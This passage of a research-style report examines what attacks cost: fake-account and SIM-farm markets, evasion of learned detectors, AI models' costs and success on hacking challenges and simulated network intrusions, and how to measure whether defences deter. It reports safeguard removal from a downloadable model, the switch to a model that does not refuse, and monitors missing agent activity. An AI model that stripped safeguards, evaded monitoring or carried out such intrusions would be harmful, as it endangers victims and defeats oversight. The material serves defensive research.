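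The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. These rules protect some platforms more than others. WhatsApp and Telegram show an account's phone number, so an influence campaign aimed at Japan needs Japanese numbers. On Facebook, a campaign can use accounts registered wherever they are cheapest.

Prices also rise when more people want to buy. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. A price rise alone therefore doesn't show that a defence worked. Researchers also need to know how many accounts people buy, because a tighter check should reduce sales, while growing demand increases them.

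Governments have started to act against the suppliers, who run racks of SIM cards known as SIM farms. In October 2025, the EU police agency Europol announced it had shut down a network with more than 40,000 active SIM cards. ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025) links the network to 49 million accounts. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, and sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling those of other countries. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Reform.news' *Infrawatch Identifies Belarusian Link in Global SIM Farm Network for Fraud* reports that researchers found at least 87 active farms in 17 countries.

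### How do real attackers get past learned defences?

Research on evasion often assumes that attackers compute gradients, which measure how each small change to an input affects a model's score. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers mostly use simple tricks and guesswork. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved computing gradients.

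The researchers also obtained data from a company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

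This sample can't answer the question. A carefully calculated disguise would aim to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and the experts would never have seen such a page. The researchers say they cannot yet prove their claim.

Gradients may also be of little use to attackers because the model is only one part of the defence. The first layers of Facebook's spam filter block attacks that send large numbers of messages or trial queries, and Facebook uses deep learning only on the few events that get through. The filter's response combines several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused it.

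In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so the attack with the fewest queries was not the quickest. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning and found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted the attacker's working time.

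Later evidence mostly supports their argument, though indirectly. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 made thousands of failed attempts and did not need a precisely calculated disguise. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) also note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger systems. But if attackers choose simple methods because complicated ones take too much skilled work, AI could change that choice.

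### What AI does to the attacker's bill

In measurements from 2026, the computing for many attack tasks cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave AI models three attempts at each of 39 hacking challenges, with a spending limit on every attempt. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) collects figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic.

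| Task | Model | Cost per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | GPT-5.5 | $0.36 on average | 94% solved |
| Hacking challenges | DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.42 on average | 86% solved |
| Analysing an unfamiliar program, about 12 hours' work for an expert | GPT-5.5 | $1.73 | Solved in 10 minutes |
| Turning a published Chrome fix into an exploit | GLM-5.3-Flash | $20.40 | Worked after 8 hours |
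| 32-step attack on a simulated company | GLM-5.2 | $46 (estimate) | Not finished |
| 32-step attack on a simulated company | Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | Not finished |

Kassianik and colleagues report a higher figure for GPT-5.5, $1.16 per solved challenge. However, they divide the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round, so each successful attempt cost about a third as much, or 39 cents, including the cost of failed attempts.

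AISI reported in May that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. AISI has not published the cost, but Crosley estimates a few hundred dollars per run, because the model costs five times as much as Opus per token (a piece of text that a model reads or writes). If a run costs $425, each completed attack costs about $700, counting the failed runs.

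Spending more improves results, but each further gain costs more. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that using ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill. When Kassianik and colleagues raised the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt, it succeeded 12 more times in 117 attempts. Each additional success cost about $1.50, compared with 34 cents for the earlier ones.

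AI doesn't always save time on a single attack. *Security Jujitsu*, a newsletter, quotes an estimate that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the 32-step attack. The best run by Opus 4.6 took about ten hours to complete steps that would take the expert about six hours. But an attacker can run many copies of a model at once, and human experts are scarce.

Safeguards may add little to these costs. In the hacking challenges, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none, so an attacker could use it instead. Crosley also reports that a team with no previous experience removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, for about $4,400. Other developers published versions without safeguards within days of the model's release, so later attackers don't have to pay for the work.

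Defenders benefit from cheaper AI too, but more in some tasks than in others. AISI used a model to find a chain of weaknesses in its own research platform for under £150 in tokens, though its most experienced engineers still had to separate the important reports from the rest. Kassianik and colleagues had models answer questions about recorded break-ins. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, because success depended more on choosing the right searches than on how much computing the model used. The models may have seen some answers in training, since the questions had been public for years.

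### Costs that AI labour leaves in place

Cheaper labour doesn't reduce the cost of identities. In the earlier trial-and-error example, an attacker needed an average of 200 tries and lost 199 accounts. Suppose each try costs $5 in human labour and each account costs $2.

| | Labour | Accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work at $5 per try | $1,000 | $398 | $1,398 |
| AI work at 5 cents per try | $10 | $398 | $408 |
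| AI work, with 10-cent accounts | $10 | $20 | $30 |

Once AI does the work, accounts make up almost all of the attacker's costs, so raising their price matters much more. But at the UK's average price of 10 cents for a phone check, accounts hardly limit the attacker.

The risk of detection doesn't necessarily fall either. AISI points out that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that the models face no penalty for setting off alarms. If each of the 32 steps instead had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm that ended the attack, only 19% of attempts would avoid every alarm, which would cut a 60% success rate to about 12%. *Hacking the Hackers* found that AI models are also more likely than people to fall for traps.

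The penalty an attacker faces depends on whether the defender notices the attack. Crosley reports that when AISI tested agents on a copy of its own platform, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of their activity. A more advanced monitor flagged some of it as unusual.

AI also can't remove the limits on what a stealthy attack can achieve. In the water-tank example, the cumulative-sum test allows the same error whether a person or a model calculates the false readings. AI may still help more attackers reach that limit by calculating the readings for them.

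None of these tests measures the full cost of a real fraud or intrusion. The hacking challenges involve no victims or stolen money, and the 32-step attack begins after the attacker gains access to the network. Someone who wants to profit from a real attack also has to get in, avoid detection and turn whatever they steal into money.

### Did the higher price stop anyone?

Researchers can buy accounts and record what they paid, but they can't see the attacks that people decided not to make. A fall in blocked attacks may mean attackers gave up, went elsewhere or found a way past the defence.

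*Adding a Recovery Phone Number Blocks 100% of Automated Bot Attacks* (Bisson, 2019) describes a year-long study by Google and two universities, which found that adding a phone number to an account stopped every automated attempt to take it over. This is strong evidence that the check protects the accounts that use it, but counting blocked attacks doesn't show whether the attackers moved on to accounts without a phone number.

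Repeating the same purchase at intervals gives a better idea of whether defences are improving. In 2024, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on communication and propaganda, repeated a 2022 experiment in which it bought fake activity on social media. Most platforms had improved only slightly, and the researchers suspected that new EU rules had made little difference to detection. But two rounds of purchases aren't enough to separate the effect of the rules from that of other changes over those two years.

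Thomas and colleagues come closer to showing cause and effect because they know when Google acted and which phone numbers it restricted. The price recovered after the crackdown, and the merchants stopped relying on their main source of numbers. A comparison with similar accounts at a company that hadn't changed its checks would have strengthened the evidence, since prices might have risen that winter anyway.

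Researchers could estimate the effect of the UK's law against SIM farms by comparing price changes in the UK with those in similar countries. Suppose the price of a UK phone check rises from 10 to 30 cents after the law takes effect, while the price in similar countries rises from 20 to 25 cents. The law's estimated effect is the extra 15-cent increase in the UK. If British buyers switch to foreign numbers, they will push up prices in the comparison countries, and the estimate will be too low.

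Randomised experiments would give stronger evidence. The Tularosa Study of decoys was one, but its participants were paid to attack and could not choose another victim. A platform could improve on this by introducing a stricter check in randomly chosen countries first, then comparing prices, sales and later abuse. Choosing individual sign-ups at random would work less well, because an attacker who met the stricter check could try again until they got the easier one. The country experiment would be most informative on a service like WhatsApp, where attackers can't easily replace one country's phone numbers with another's.
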